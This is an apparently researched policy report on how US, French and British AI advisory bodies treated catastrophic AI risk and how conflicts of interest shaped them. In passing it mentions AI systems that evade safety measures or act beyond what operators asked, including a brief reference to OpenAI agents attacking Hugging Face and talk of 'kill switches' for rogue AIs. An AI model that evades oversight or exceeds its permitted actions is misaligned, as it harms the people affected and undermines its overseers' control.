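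There is no evidence that the statement was a reply to Larsen. It does not mention his submission, and members may have written it before the submission arrived. Its two sentences would have appealed to different members. People who had worked on civil rights or for unions had reason to want attention kept on existing harms, while companies had an obvious interest in opportunities. Industry members may have pushed for the statement, but a majority from outside industry could have supported it for their own reasons.

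### The findings published the same month

The committee discussed catastrophe at greater length that October in *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (NAIAC, 2023), which drew on the August hearing. The paper listed three kinds of threat: misuse, accidents and AI that gets round safety measures; economic and social harm; and catastrophic risk. The catastrophic risks included cyberattacks, bioweapons and AI acting in ways its developers did not fully understand, but also election meddling and polarisation on social media. Only some of these could cause mass deaths or the failure of critical systems.

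Members added that experts disagreed about whether superhuman AI was feasible. They also thought many of the catastrophic risks were ordinary ones "taken to their extreme".

The committee passed on what these experts wanted done but left out much of their reasoning. Its paper omits Bengio's five-year estimate and mentions only that experts differ on timing. The footnotes cite a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics for the idea that AI might act unpredictably. They cite Bengio's Senate testimony for the need for research, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's for international coordination.

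The remedies were close to what Larsen and Bengio had asked for. They included licensing and registration of certain AI systems, outside verification, "kill switches" for rogue AIs, classified research on loss of control, and cooperation with countries beyond America's traditional allies. The committee presented these as experts' suggestions and endorsed none individually. It also relayed the view that risk lies in how people use AI and not in the technology itself, which is hard to reconcile with licensing models before anyone has used them. Members did not choose between the two approaches, and they often did not identify which witness made which proposal, so a reader can't separate industry's suggestions from those of independent experts.

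### The 2024 paper on AI safety

On March 5, 2024, the committee held a hearing on what "AI safety" should mean. The resulting paper, NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), thanks 15 experts. One worked for Google DeepMind, one worked for OpenAI, and one ran the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Most of the others were academics or worked for non-profits. Bengio and Larsen were not among the 15.

The paper describes the evidence for potentially catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative". The evidence cited for that sentence came from two computer science professors, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown. This makes it less likely that companies were playing down the danger, although four of the six members named as contributors were from industry. The description was also reasonable in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

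Despite that judgement, the committee did not advise the government to ignore catastrophic risks. It recommended that the new US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, cover both near-term and long-term risks, and simple automated systems as well as frontier models. It included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in the definition of AI safety. Members also asked for substantial research funding because tests of AI safety were still poorly developed.

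The committee's three documents are compatible but differ in emphasis. In the October findings, the committee treats catastrophe as one category of risk among several and passes on strong remedies. In the 2024 paper, it is more doubtful about the evidence but still says the government should prepare. The two-sentence statement is the most one-sided because its only warning is against paying too much attention to existential risk. The 2024 paper warns against concentrating on "any one dimension of risk at the expense of others", a rule that an institute studying only bias would break as much as one studying only extinction. That rule is a better guide than the statement for a government that doesn't know how large each risk is.

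### Do extreme risks crowd out present ones?

The statement reflects the common argument that work on extinction risk takes legislators' limited time and agencies' limited staff away from AI that discriminates against job applicants or helps police watch people. Present harms have victims who can be identified and helped now. Talk of a distant danger may also benefit companies if it delays rules on the products they already sell. The dispute was public well before October. Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence "Godfathers" Call for Regulation* covered both Bengio's fears and warnings from rights groups that AI "encodes oppression".

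Some of the committee's own evidence seems to support the argument. Its 2024 paper cites a finding that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what systems could do, rather than how people interacted with them or how they affected society. Present harms were getting too little testing, but fear of catastrophe wasn't necessarily the cause, because companies also measure capability to improve and sell their products. The same paper puts safety research of all kinds at 2% of AI research, so ordinary AI development took up far more of researchers' attention than either present or catastrophic risks.

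NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), the archive list, contains 33 of the committee's papers. Judging by their titles, only two are mainly about existential or future risks, and one of those is the statement itself. A few others deal with safety more broadly, and most are on subjects such as AI literacy, procurement, policing, civil rights and work. Extreme risks did not crowd out present ones on this committee, but it is only one body, and its members were on guard against that happening.

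Another reply is that the two sets of risks often call for the same work. Bengio listed bias and loss of control together. A government that can inspect AI systems and learn about accidents is better placed to deal with both. On opportunities, Bengio accepted that AI could be worth quadrillions of dollars, but only if people correctly identified and reduced the risks.

This reply works less well for money and staff. Larsen's licensing office would have examined frontier models and done little about a crude but biased hiring tool. An agency with one budget would eventually have to choose between the two risks, and the choice should depend on the size of each and how much the agency could reduce it. The committee's statement gives no guidance on either. Its appeal to existing harms also has a weakness, because measures to prevent a catastrophe have to be in place before there are any victims.

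### What the government took up

President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. NAIAC's *In Support of the Executive Order* (2023) strongly backed it. The committee also claimed some of the credit, listing eight measures in the order that matched its recommendations. None of the eight deals specifically with catastrophic risk.

NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) compares passages of the order with the committee's advice from May 2023. The two match closely on chief AI officers, which the committee had proposed for federal agencies and the order required at each one. Other matches are looser. The committee wanted a council to coordinate policy on emerging technology, and the White House created one for AI alone. The committee had also suggested that at least three agencies try NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and the order told a range of agencies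 to adopt it.

These matches are good evidence that the advice was in line with policy, but weaker evidence that it caused the policy. The order credits a separate task force for one of them, a pilot scheme giving researchers access to computing power and data. The advice also predates the October papers, so the order cannot show whether anyone in government acted on the statement about existential risk. That statement also made no request that an official could carry out.

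The committee followed the government's lead on safety. The administration launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in December NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) urged the government to give the institute the resources to lead research as a neutral federal body. The 2024 safety paper does not recommend Larsen's chip registry, licences or power to pause projects.

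### After the change of president

The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed four more members in 2024, among them Aneesh Chopra, the first US chief technology officer. Most of the original members kept their outside jobs while they served, so few switched between government and industry jobs. Keith Strier was a vice president at Nvidia when he joined, and an archived copy of the committee's page, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee*, later lists him at AMD, a rival chipmaker.

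The committee was preparing for a new administration before the election. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Agenda* (2024) for October 10 includes discussion of a draft "Transition Report". President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, removing the legal basis for much of the uptake the committee had claimed for its recommendations. NIST's archive list is dated the following day, and most of its links lead to Internet Archive copies rather than the White House site that had hosted the papers.

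Most members' terms were due to end in April 2025, while those of the four newcomers run until September 2027. The commerce secretary could reappoint the original members for a second term, but it is unclear whether that happened or whether the committee has met since.

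## France's Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2023–2024

France's prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up the Artificial Intelligence Commission on September 19, 2023, a few weeks before the American advisory committee published its two sentences on existential risk. The French commission's task was to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". Like the American security commission, it was instructed from the start to advance the technology, but it had only about six months to work and no role after delivering its report to President Macron in March 2024. Unlike the American statement, the French report gave reasons for playing down the risk of extinction, so readers can check them.

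### Who sat

The commission's co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, an elite college in Paris. The commission had 15 members, including the co-chairs, and 15 rapporteurs assisted it.

Four of the 15 came from industry:

- Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, the French developer of AI models;
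- Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist;
- Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google;
- Bernard Charlès, who ran Dassault Systèmes, a design-software company that also sells cloud computing.

The four members counted as AI industry held 27% of the commission's 15 seats, compared with a third on the American security commission and 44% on the advisory committee. The count leaves out Luc Julia, chief scientist at the carmaker Renault, which uses AI more than it sells it, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who worked as a consultant. O was not an independent expert either, because he held shares in Mistral and advised the company on public affairs. Including him would bring the total to five, two of them from Mistral, which was then five months old.

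The other members included a trade unionist, a professor of copyright law and several public researchers. None was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. LeCun was one of the best-known sceptics of such risk. He had shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but unlike them he did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) says members served in a personal capacity and lists them without their employers, so readers would have to look up most of their affiliations. In its account of the commission's methods, a paragraph promises independence from "the executive and legislative powers" but doesn't mention independence from companies or describe any procedure for declaring interests or for recusal. Members gave the report their "general approval", and the recommendations represent "a majority consensus",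 so some members may have disagreed with parts of it.

### Whom they heard

The commission reports 600 hearings, 200 unsolicited contacts, 23 plenary sessions and 7,000 contributors to a public consultation on Agora, a government app. Elsewhere, the report refers to hearings with 600 *people*, as Bouverot did when addressing Parliament. Either figure is large for six months. The report's contents page shows no list of those heard, so readers cannot tell from it how many came from companies or whether anyone argued for taking extinction seriously.

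On March 26, 2024, the co-chairs appeared before OPECST, Parliament's technology assessment office, and named a few of those they had consulted. According to OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), these included Cédric Villani, the mathematician who wrote France's first AI strategy in 2018, and the CNIL, the data protection authority. Bouverot also mentioned a recent conversation with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had told her that ChatGPT's success forced the company to ask Microsoft for another supercomputer.

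### Six lines of action and €25 billion

The report makes 25 recommendations, which its executive summary groups into six lines of action. The summary gives a separate sum of money for only two of those lines.

| Line of action | Main proposals | Sum given in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Training and awareness | Public debates, "AI cafés", lifelong training | None |
| Investment | A "France & AI" fund; steering savings towards innovation | €10 billion |
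| Computing power | Public guarantees for new computing centres; a tax credit for training models | None |
| Data | Faster access to health data; a wider mandate for the CNIL | None |
| Public research | Less paperwork, better pay, twice the resources for AI | None |
| Global governance | A World AI Organization; a fund for public-interest AI; a share of computing power for poorer countries | €500 million a year for the public-interest fund |

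The whole plan would cost the public €5 billion a year for five years, or 0.3% of public spending. Aghion told Parliament that France had put about €3 billion into AI over eight years, so the commission wanted annual spending to rise more than thirteenfold. He also said that only €3 billion of the €10 billion investment fund would be public money, with the rest coming from private capital, mainly from large companies.

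Mistral stood to gain from much of this. The tax credit was for companies that rent computing power in France to develop AI. By the commission's account, only two French companies appeared in a leading ranking of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The commission also backed open models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral and Meta had both released such models.

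Other recommendations were less convenient for the members' employers. The commission objected that three American companies take 80% of the growth in French cloud spending, and it wanted European competition law used to stop anyone dominating AI. Aghion told Parliament that Google was one of the three companies that dominate the cloud. The report matches the interests of French industry, which the government had asked the members to promote, much more closely than those of industry in general.

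### "Should we be afraid of AI?"

The first part of the report, "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", contains 12 questions. Two bear directly on catastrophe: whether people should be afraid of AI, and whether they should prepare for an AI smarter than themselves. The other ten concern topics such as jobs, growth, art and the environment.

Asked whether AI should be feared, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission answers "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." Its discussion starts from the 2023 extinction statement, but the footnote cites a different document, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The discrepancy matters because many people who worry about extinction reject a pause, so a reader who followed the footnote would find the document that is easier to dismiss.

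The commission then compares this fear to many earlier fears of new technology. People once thought that the speed of trains would blind passengers, and a drawing from 1900 shows the public's terror of electricity. The commission also acknowledges that railways caused serious accidents and that governments had to respond. The comparison makes a good case for regulation but is a poor guide to extinction risk, because a society can learn from a train crash and build safer trains, whereas the people issuing the warnings fear an accident that no one would survive.

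The report then sorts the risks into three kinds: imperfection, which covers errors and bias; malicious use, which covers crime, surveillance and weapons; and systemic risks, which affect society as a whole. A chart lists the systemic risks as including lost jobs, concentrated power, "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident". Loss of control could fall under either of the last two.

The commission is most specific about weapons. It says generative AI does not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search does. The only source it cites for this is a 2024 study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study's title refers only to large-scale biological attacks. The finding was relevant and recent, but it could not support a claim about chemical weapons, and it concerned the models of the time.

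On cybercrime, the commission saw "nothing to suggest" that AI would permanently shift the balance between criminals and defenders, provided the defenders adopted it too. It cited no evidence for this. The cybersecurity results in the 2026 International AI Safety Report don't settle which side benefits in the long run, but they make the commission's confidence in 2024 look premature.

The commission argued that no AI could yet surpass people at every task, "let alone" threaten humanity's existence. It concluded that such prospects could not be the "alpha and omega" of French policy because they "are still hypothetical and may never materialize".

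The premise that "today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity" was true in March 2024, but almost nobody who signed the extinction statement had claimed otherwise. They were concerned about later systems, and whether one of those might end humanity is the question that matters for a five-year plan.

The commission looked much further ahead for benefits than for risks. It estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to annual French output after ten years, and thought it might permanently raise the growth rate by speeding up innovation, though it called this effect uncertain. One defence of this double standard is that growth can be projected from the past effects of electricity and computing, as Aghion told Parliament, whereas there is no such record for extinction. Even so, the commission treated uncertainty as a reason to spend when it considered growth, but as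 a reason for calm when it considered disaster.

In his testimony, Aghion listed AI's ability to improve itself among the reasons for hope, because it would make AI an extraordinary research tool. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later cited AI's growing role in its own development as a main reason for slowing down.

The commission was more cautious than its tone suggests. It wrote that hypothetical dangers "call for vigilance" and that France had to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. It also wanted the World AI Organization to set *binding* standards for AI systems and for how they are audited. These measures would be useful even to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high, and they went further than what the American committee had endorsed in its statement five months earlier.

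In Parliament, deputies and senators asked for an hour and a half about jobs, deepfakes, fraud, rural areas and health data, but nobody mentioned extinction or loss of control. Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who opened the second set of remarks, hoped that better public knowledge would lead to less "science fiction" and more action. By "science fiction" he meant mass unemployment on one side and miracle growth on the other.

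### The counter-report and the members' interests

Critics answered the commission's report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("our ambition for France"), with a counter-report called *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("our fears for France"). The counter-report compared the commission's report with foreign ones, argued that it had left out important risks, and made allegations about four commission members.

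The commission discussed extinction and gave its reasons, so the complaint about omissions is only partly fair if it concerns that subject. The stronger criticism is that the discussion was brief and relied on very little evidence. The best primary evidence on the members' interests is the testimony that Mensch and O gave under oath in May 2026 to a National Assembly inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology.

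Anyone who knew Arthur Mensch's job at Mistral in 2023 knew that he would benefit from public money for French AI. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026), he says that Mistral was founded on April 28, 2023, and puts its value at €12 billion, with 1,000 employees. The remedy for such conflicts of interest is to list the commission members' employers in its report.

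Mensch's testimony also shows how a member of the commission saw catastrophic risk two years later. When a deputy asked about Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, Mensch replied that one American competitor was very good at the "marketing of fear". He said that such abilities had been growing steadily and predictably at every company for six months, and that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos.

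This is a reasonable objection to the idea that one company has a uniquely dangerous product, but it is weaker evidence that the danger is small. If several companies have the same ability, and some release models for anyone to download, more people can misuse it. Mensch himself said that France could not let a foreign model scan its army's code, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the fear is mostly marketing.

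### Cédric O, from minister to Mistral

Cédric O's case is harder because he moved from government to a company and then to a body advising the government. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, read out the dates of these moves at the start of the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026).

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| May 2017 – March 2019 | Adviser on the digital economy to the president and prime minister |
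| March 2019 – May 2022 | Secretary of state for digital affairs |
| April 2023 | Co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, through his consulting firm Nopeunteo |
| September 2023 | Member of the AI commission |
| February 2024 | End of his role as Mistral's public affairs adviser |

After he left office, France's transparency authority, which reviews former ministers' private-sector work, set conditions on what he could do. His involvement with Mistral began 11 months after he left the ministry, but nobody at the hearing asked whether he had followed the conditions. Nothing in his testimony suggests that he broke them.

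The last two dates matter most for the commission because, by its own account, its members formed their convictions between September 2023 and February 2024. O was therefore Mistral's paid or equity-holding adviser on public affairs for roughly the whole time he was advising the government on AI. This may not have changed any of the recommendations, since Mensch was also a member and could speak for the company. But readers who saw a former minister on the list could assume he spoke for the public interest.

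It is uncertain whether O should be called a co-founder of Mistral. Latombe called him one, and O said he had co-founded the company, but Mensch, testifying the day before, named only Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as his co-founders. When the chair asked O to declare any interests, he mentioned Mistral and a newer company of his own but did not say whether he still held Mistral shares.

Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, put the main charge to O. She understood that his position on European regulation had shifted as the legislation developed, and that he had begun the process in government and ended it at Mistral. O replied that she was confusing different laws. As minister, he had completed negotiations on the EU's two laws for large online platforms, which he still considered excellent. Talks on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, had begun while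 he was in office, but he said the parts he opposed appeared only in September 2023. He said his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations to prove it.

The transcript includes no evidence for O's claim that he has been consistent, so the claim remains unproven. If the disputed rules first appeared in September 2023, he had never taken a position on them as minister. He can have been consistent only in his broader view, which he repeated to the inquiry, that Europe is too afraid of innovation. When he took his first recorded position on the rules for powerful models, he had a stake in a company that makes such models.

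His objection to those rules deserves an answer on its merits. He told the Assemblée nationale that the European Commission had "woken up" after Elon Musk's letter on the risks of AI and had rushed to regulate large models. This was probably the same pause letter that the French commission cited by mistake. He argued that Europe was, for the first time, regulating a technology rather than its uses. Borrowing an example from Luc Julia, his former colleague on the commission, he said that no law governs hammers, but it is illegal to hit someone with one. A model trained with a great deal of computing power might be used only to study clouds for the weather service.

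Chatelain answered that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She was talking about the algorithms of online platforms, but her point applies even more to AI agents. A rule about uses works when a person chooses the use. It gives no protection if the system does something its operators never asked for, and it comes too late for a model that anyone can download. O's argument about cost is stronger. He said that Mistral could afford the lawyers but a small new company might not. But he overstated the burden when he said that developers above a certain threshold had to seek authorisation. The act requires them to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the risks.

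O supported some regulation. His new company sells AI for education directly to parents, and he regretted that the EU was postponing its rules for high-risk uses such as products for children. He said those rules were bad for his business but should still apply, which is some evidence that his views do not simply follow his investments.

### What Parliament's own office concluded

In November 2024, eight months after questioning the co-chairs, OPECST published its own assessment of generative AI, written by three elected members, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin. They examined eleven examples outside Europe and about ten projects for governing AI worldwide. They made 18 recommendations, including five for France to support at a summit in Paris in February 2025.

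Sabatou and colleagues, legislators who did not work for AI companies, trace public attitudes partly to science fiction, which they think has produced both excessive hopes and fears that are "not always justified". This is milder than the commission's reference to "horror scenarios" and leaves room for fears that are justified, but the broad diagnosis is the same. The similarity suggests that company employees were not the reason for the commission's calm about catastrophe.

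When OPECST met to examine the report, its first vice-president, Pierre Henriet, said that a technological revolution had occurred in the six years since Villani's strategy and that another might come in the next six. This was a better argument for preparing than any in the commission's chapter on fear. At a hearing on new developments in AI in the 2025–26 session, the opening remarks published by the Assemblée nationale still listed employment, the environment and copyright among the main worries.

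### What became of the advice

The commission wanted a new national strategy by the middle of 2024, reviewed at least once a year, but had no means of pressing for one. When Henriet asked the co-chairs in March 2024 who would oversee the recommendations, Bouverot asked Parliament the same question and wondered whether the commission might be asked to follow up every six months. A senator replied that the commission's members were welcome to take an interest in what happened next.

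The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit court, divides the national AI strategy into a first phase from 2018 to 2022 and a second from 2023 to 2025, which aimed to spread AI through the economy. The second phase began before the commission met, so it is difficult to credit the commission with measures that fit the strategy already under way.

Some later initiatives resembled the commission's proposals. In early 2025 the government created a national institute to evaluate AI systems and study their safety, which is close to what the commission had asked for, although Britain and the United States had set up similar bodies in 2023. Bouverot was Macron's special envoy for the Paris summit on February 10 and 11, 2025. Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, began there with $400 million. Martin Tisné, another member of the commission, founded it. The commission had proposed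 a similar fund with €500 million *a year*. The World AI Organization it proposed, which would have set binding standards, has not been created. At a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, one speaker said the summit was partly meant to increase French influence among nations.

Computing power has attracted the most money, and much of it is foreign. A deputy told the inquiry in 2026 that Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment fund MGX had put €35 billion into Campus IA, a data centre project east of Paris with Nvidia as a partner. Mensch said Mistral had only a tiny share in the project and that part of the site would supply the big American cloud companies. France is getting the computing centres the commission wanted, but they provide less of the independence that was supposed to justify building them.

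Two years later, O told the inquiry that the state had no money left to invest in digital infrastructure or services, and that European companies still had to look to America for large sums. As an example of progress, he cited LeCun, who had recently founded a start-up and raised about €1 billion within weeks. O thought this would have been impossible in Europe ten years earlier, but he doubted that anyone in Europe could finance the next round.

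France has since replaced its standing digital council, which commission member Gilles Babinet used to co-chair, with an AI and Digital Council. The new council gave the government a permanent source of advice on AI in place of a commission that disbanded after six months. Bouverot, one of the report's two principal authors, became one of the council's first co-chairs, which put her in a position to ask what had happened to the report.

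## Britain's AI adviser, his move to Anthropic and Parliament's questions

Britain relied on one person for much of its advice on AI, whereas France divided the work among 15. Britain's adviser was Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised prime ministers from both main parties. He helped prepare the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, wrote the government's plan for AI growth in 2025 and joined Anthropic in September 2026. He was still chairing a public research agency when he joined, and the letters about whether he could do both jobs give an unusually full account of how a government handles an adviser's conflict of interest. That autumn MPs were also trying to get evidence about catastrophic risk from the AI companies and the people who had left them.

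### From Bletchley to a plan for growth

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which recruits would-be founders and invests in the companies they start, some of which work on AI. This report therefore classifies him as already part of industry when the government first sought his help. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science.

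In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made Clifford one of his two representatives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Before the summit, the two had to settle the agenda with other governments and the companies. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the resulting declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Clifford also advised the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) tests powerful models for dangerous abilities.

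Clifford took catastrophic risk seriously. In a television interview in June 2023, he said AI models could within two years pose threats that might kill "many humans", though he later complained that the headlines had made him sound more alarmed than he was.

In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Clifford how Britain could make the most of AI, and in January 2025 it published his *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, with 50 recommendations. Most were about getting more AI built and used. Clifford wanted twenty times as much public computing power by 2030, zones where data centres would get planning permission faster, and a unit to back British AI companies. On safety, he recommended that the government keep expanding AISI and pay for regulators to learn more about AI. He also wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled growth through AI. He did not ask regulators to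 report on the harms they had prevented, or propose new legal duties for developers of frontier AI.

Keir Starmer's government said it would take forward all 50 recommendations, a clearer result than the American security commission reported. Labour's 2024 manifesto had also promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. But in November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Nothing suggests that Clifford caused the delay. Ministers had asked him about opportunities, and he answered that question, much as the American and French commissions had answered theirs.

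Relying on one person reduces openness, and Britain has no equivalent of the Federal Advisory Committee Act even for committees. A year before the plan appeared, a House of Lords committee urged ministers in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) to guard against regulatory capture. The peers saw developers of open and closed models competing for rules that suited them, and wanted stronger governance and transparency in both the technology department and AISI.

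### From private notice to public resignation

Clifford gave up the prime minister's adviser role in the summer of 2025 but stayed at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, questioned the arrangement in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The science minister, McDonald (2026), gave the government's account in his reply. Together with press reports, the letters give this sequence:

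| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 31 | Officials learn that Clifford intends to take a job at Anthropic |
| August | Officials assess the conflict and agree safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant |
| September 2 | The job becomes public; Clifford plans to remain ARIA's chair |
| September 4 | Onwurah writes to the AI minister about "a clear conflict of interest" |
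| September 6 | Clifford decides to resign as chair |
| September 7 | He announces the decision; Onwurah asks further questions |
| September 18 | McDonald replies with a new set of safeguards for the handover |
| November 6 | Last day of the handover period |

Clifford's new job was managing director of international affairs, which covers Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). He would report to Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to a news report that Penfrat (2026) posted with the comment "Ah the beautiful revolving door".

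Accounts differ on why Clifford left ARIA. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes his statement that he did not want the Anthropic job to become "a distraction". Stan notes that the Guardian reported he had been forced out under pressure from senior MPs. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since an MP's public letter can make it too difficult for someone to stay in a post even if nobody asks them to resign.

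The government knew about Clifford's move to Anthropic a month before the public did. McDonald didn't say what day in August the first safeguards began, so it's unclear how long Clifford chaired ARIA with an Anthropic job ahead of him and no specific restrictions. By his own account, he also completed his first full term as chair in August. He could easily have left then, but officials worked out how he could stay.

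### Can a chair recuse himself?

The August safeguards required Clifford to recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and barred the use of ARIA's information to the company's advantage. For the two-month handover McDonald listed five:

- Clifford should stay out of discussions and decisions, including on funding, that could influence the AI sector in ways that give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
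- He should not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA should not share sensitive information about the AI sector inappropriately.
- ARIA and Anthropic should agree no partnerships during the period, and Clifford should keep away from any papers or talks about possible ones.
- He should not use the chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
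- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these measures.

The ban on partnerships is the firmest, because the department can easily check whether ARIA has signed anything with Anthropic. Most of the others depend on Clifford's own judgement. Because the first refers to *disproportionate* benefit, Clifford might still be able to take part in a decision that helped every large AI company equally, even though his employer gained.

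Recusal works best for an ordinary board member with one vote and one identifiable interest. A chair also helps to set the agenda, oversees the chief executive and sees most of the board's papers. If a British start-up asked ARIA for money to develop a cheaper chip for running AI models, for example, Anthropic might want to buy the chips or the start-up. Clifford could leave the room for the vote, but he would already know the start-up's confidential costs if he had read the application to check for a conflict.

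ARIA's staff could prevent that by screening his papers. But the more they screened, the less of the agency he could oversee, and Onwurah described much of its research as "AI-related or AI-enabled". One programme sought mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe, a subject on which Anthropic clearly has views. Recusal can therefore protect a chair's integrity only by removing him from part of the job. That is tolerable for a short handover with no Anthropic deals, but would have been much harder to justify over the years that Clifford's original plan implied.

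Onwurah had asked whether a conflict could ever be too significant for recusal to manage, and McDonald did not name one. Outsiders also have few ways to check how the safeguards worked, because Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency.

### The government's defence and the critics' case

McDonald mainly argued that officials had followed the procedure. He said they had begun an assessment when they learned of the job, applied the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and kept the safeguards under review. He said he was confident in the result and called the five measures "a comprehensive framework" for a short transition. But he had also asked officials to look at strengthening how the newly formed department handles such conflicts.

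This has some merit, since Clifford told officials before he started and the department acted before the news came out. Nobody has produced evidence that he passed information to Anthropic or steered ARIA's money towards it. But the procedure required officials to judge whether they could manage the conflict, and they concluded that they could. The arrangement collapsed within five days of the announcement, so they had misjudged how it would look to Parliament, and the code covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones.

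Darling (2026) made the critics' case most fully in an opinion article for openDemocracy, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*. Darling argued that Clifford had the phone numbers of every politician and official who mattered because the government had made him a champion of British companies, and that he would now use them for an American competitor. Darling also pointed to ARIA's £800 million budget and its confidential information about British start-ups, while Anthropic was buying small companies, including a biotech firm for a reported $400 million. He saw the move as part of a wider pattern that includes Dean Ball, a former US government adviser now at OpenAI. Darling wrote that Clifford would stay at ARIA for six more months, but McDonald's letter gave his end date as November 6.

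Darling's best point is the one about acquisitions, because it describes a specific way Anthropic could profit from what ARIA's chair knew. Leaving ARIA largely deals with that risk, at least for future information, but Clifford keeps his contacts, which are presumably part of what Anthropic was paying for. Some people in the industry were pleased. Darling quotes the head of the Startup Coalition, a trade body for the companies Darling thinks will suffer, welcoming the appointment as proof of how British Anthropic had become.

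Neither side said much about catastrophic risk, and the move's effect in that area is hard to predict. Ten days after Clifford's job became public, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. If Clifford lobbied for the company's stated policy, he would be asking governments for stricter rules on frontier AI than his own plan contained. MPs would still need to ask whether those rules also suited Anthropic.

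### Jobs after office

For most of the past fifty years, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reviewed the jobs that former ministers and senior officials wanted to take. Ministers had to consult it about any job in their first two years out of office, and it usually told them not to lobby the government during that time. It could not forbid a job or punish anyone who ignored it, and its main means of pressure was publishing its advice.

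The government abolished the committee in October 2025. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles cases involving former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles those involving senior officials. Ministers who seriously break the rules may have to repay their severance. This is a quarter of a year's ministerial salary, so losing it is unlikely to deter anyone with an offer from a leading AI company.

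Sunak's case was one of the old committee's last prominent ones. It published its advice on his jobs as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic fifteen months after he left Downing Street, and days before the committee closed. It told him not to lobby the British government for either company until two years after he left office, a period that ended in July 2026. Sunak, who was still an MP, said he would give the pay to a charity he had founded.

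George Osborne's case never reached that stage. The former chancellor left the Treasury in 2016, so the two-year rule no longer applied to him when he joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its work with national governments.

Clifford was never a minister, and more than a year passed between the end of his adviser role and Anthropic's announcement. The code that officials applied in 2026 concerned the public post he still held. If he had left ARIA in July, Onwurah would have had much less to ask about, although he would have taken the same knowledge and contacts with him. By then Anthropic had also hired Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, now a member of the House of Lords. The prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, his chief of staff and one of the two people who prepared the summit were therefore all working for the company.

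### Calling the people who left

MPs can hear about catastrophic risk without going through the government's advisers. Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs that examine the work of departments, take evidence from witnesses and publish recommendations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour MP Liam Byrne, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

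*Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning called to UK* (Koopman, 2026) reported on September 16 that Byrne had invited Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had quit Anthropic the week before. Coxon had told the BBC that unless companies slowed down, he saw a "strong chance" that AI could soon kill everyone. Others in the industry disputed this. Byrne was non-committal about what Coxon might add ("We'll see what he says"), but he did not think Britain had legal safeguards that could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

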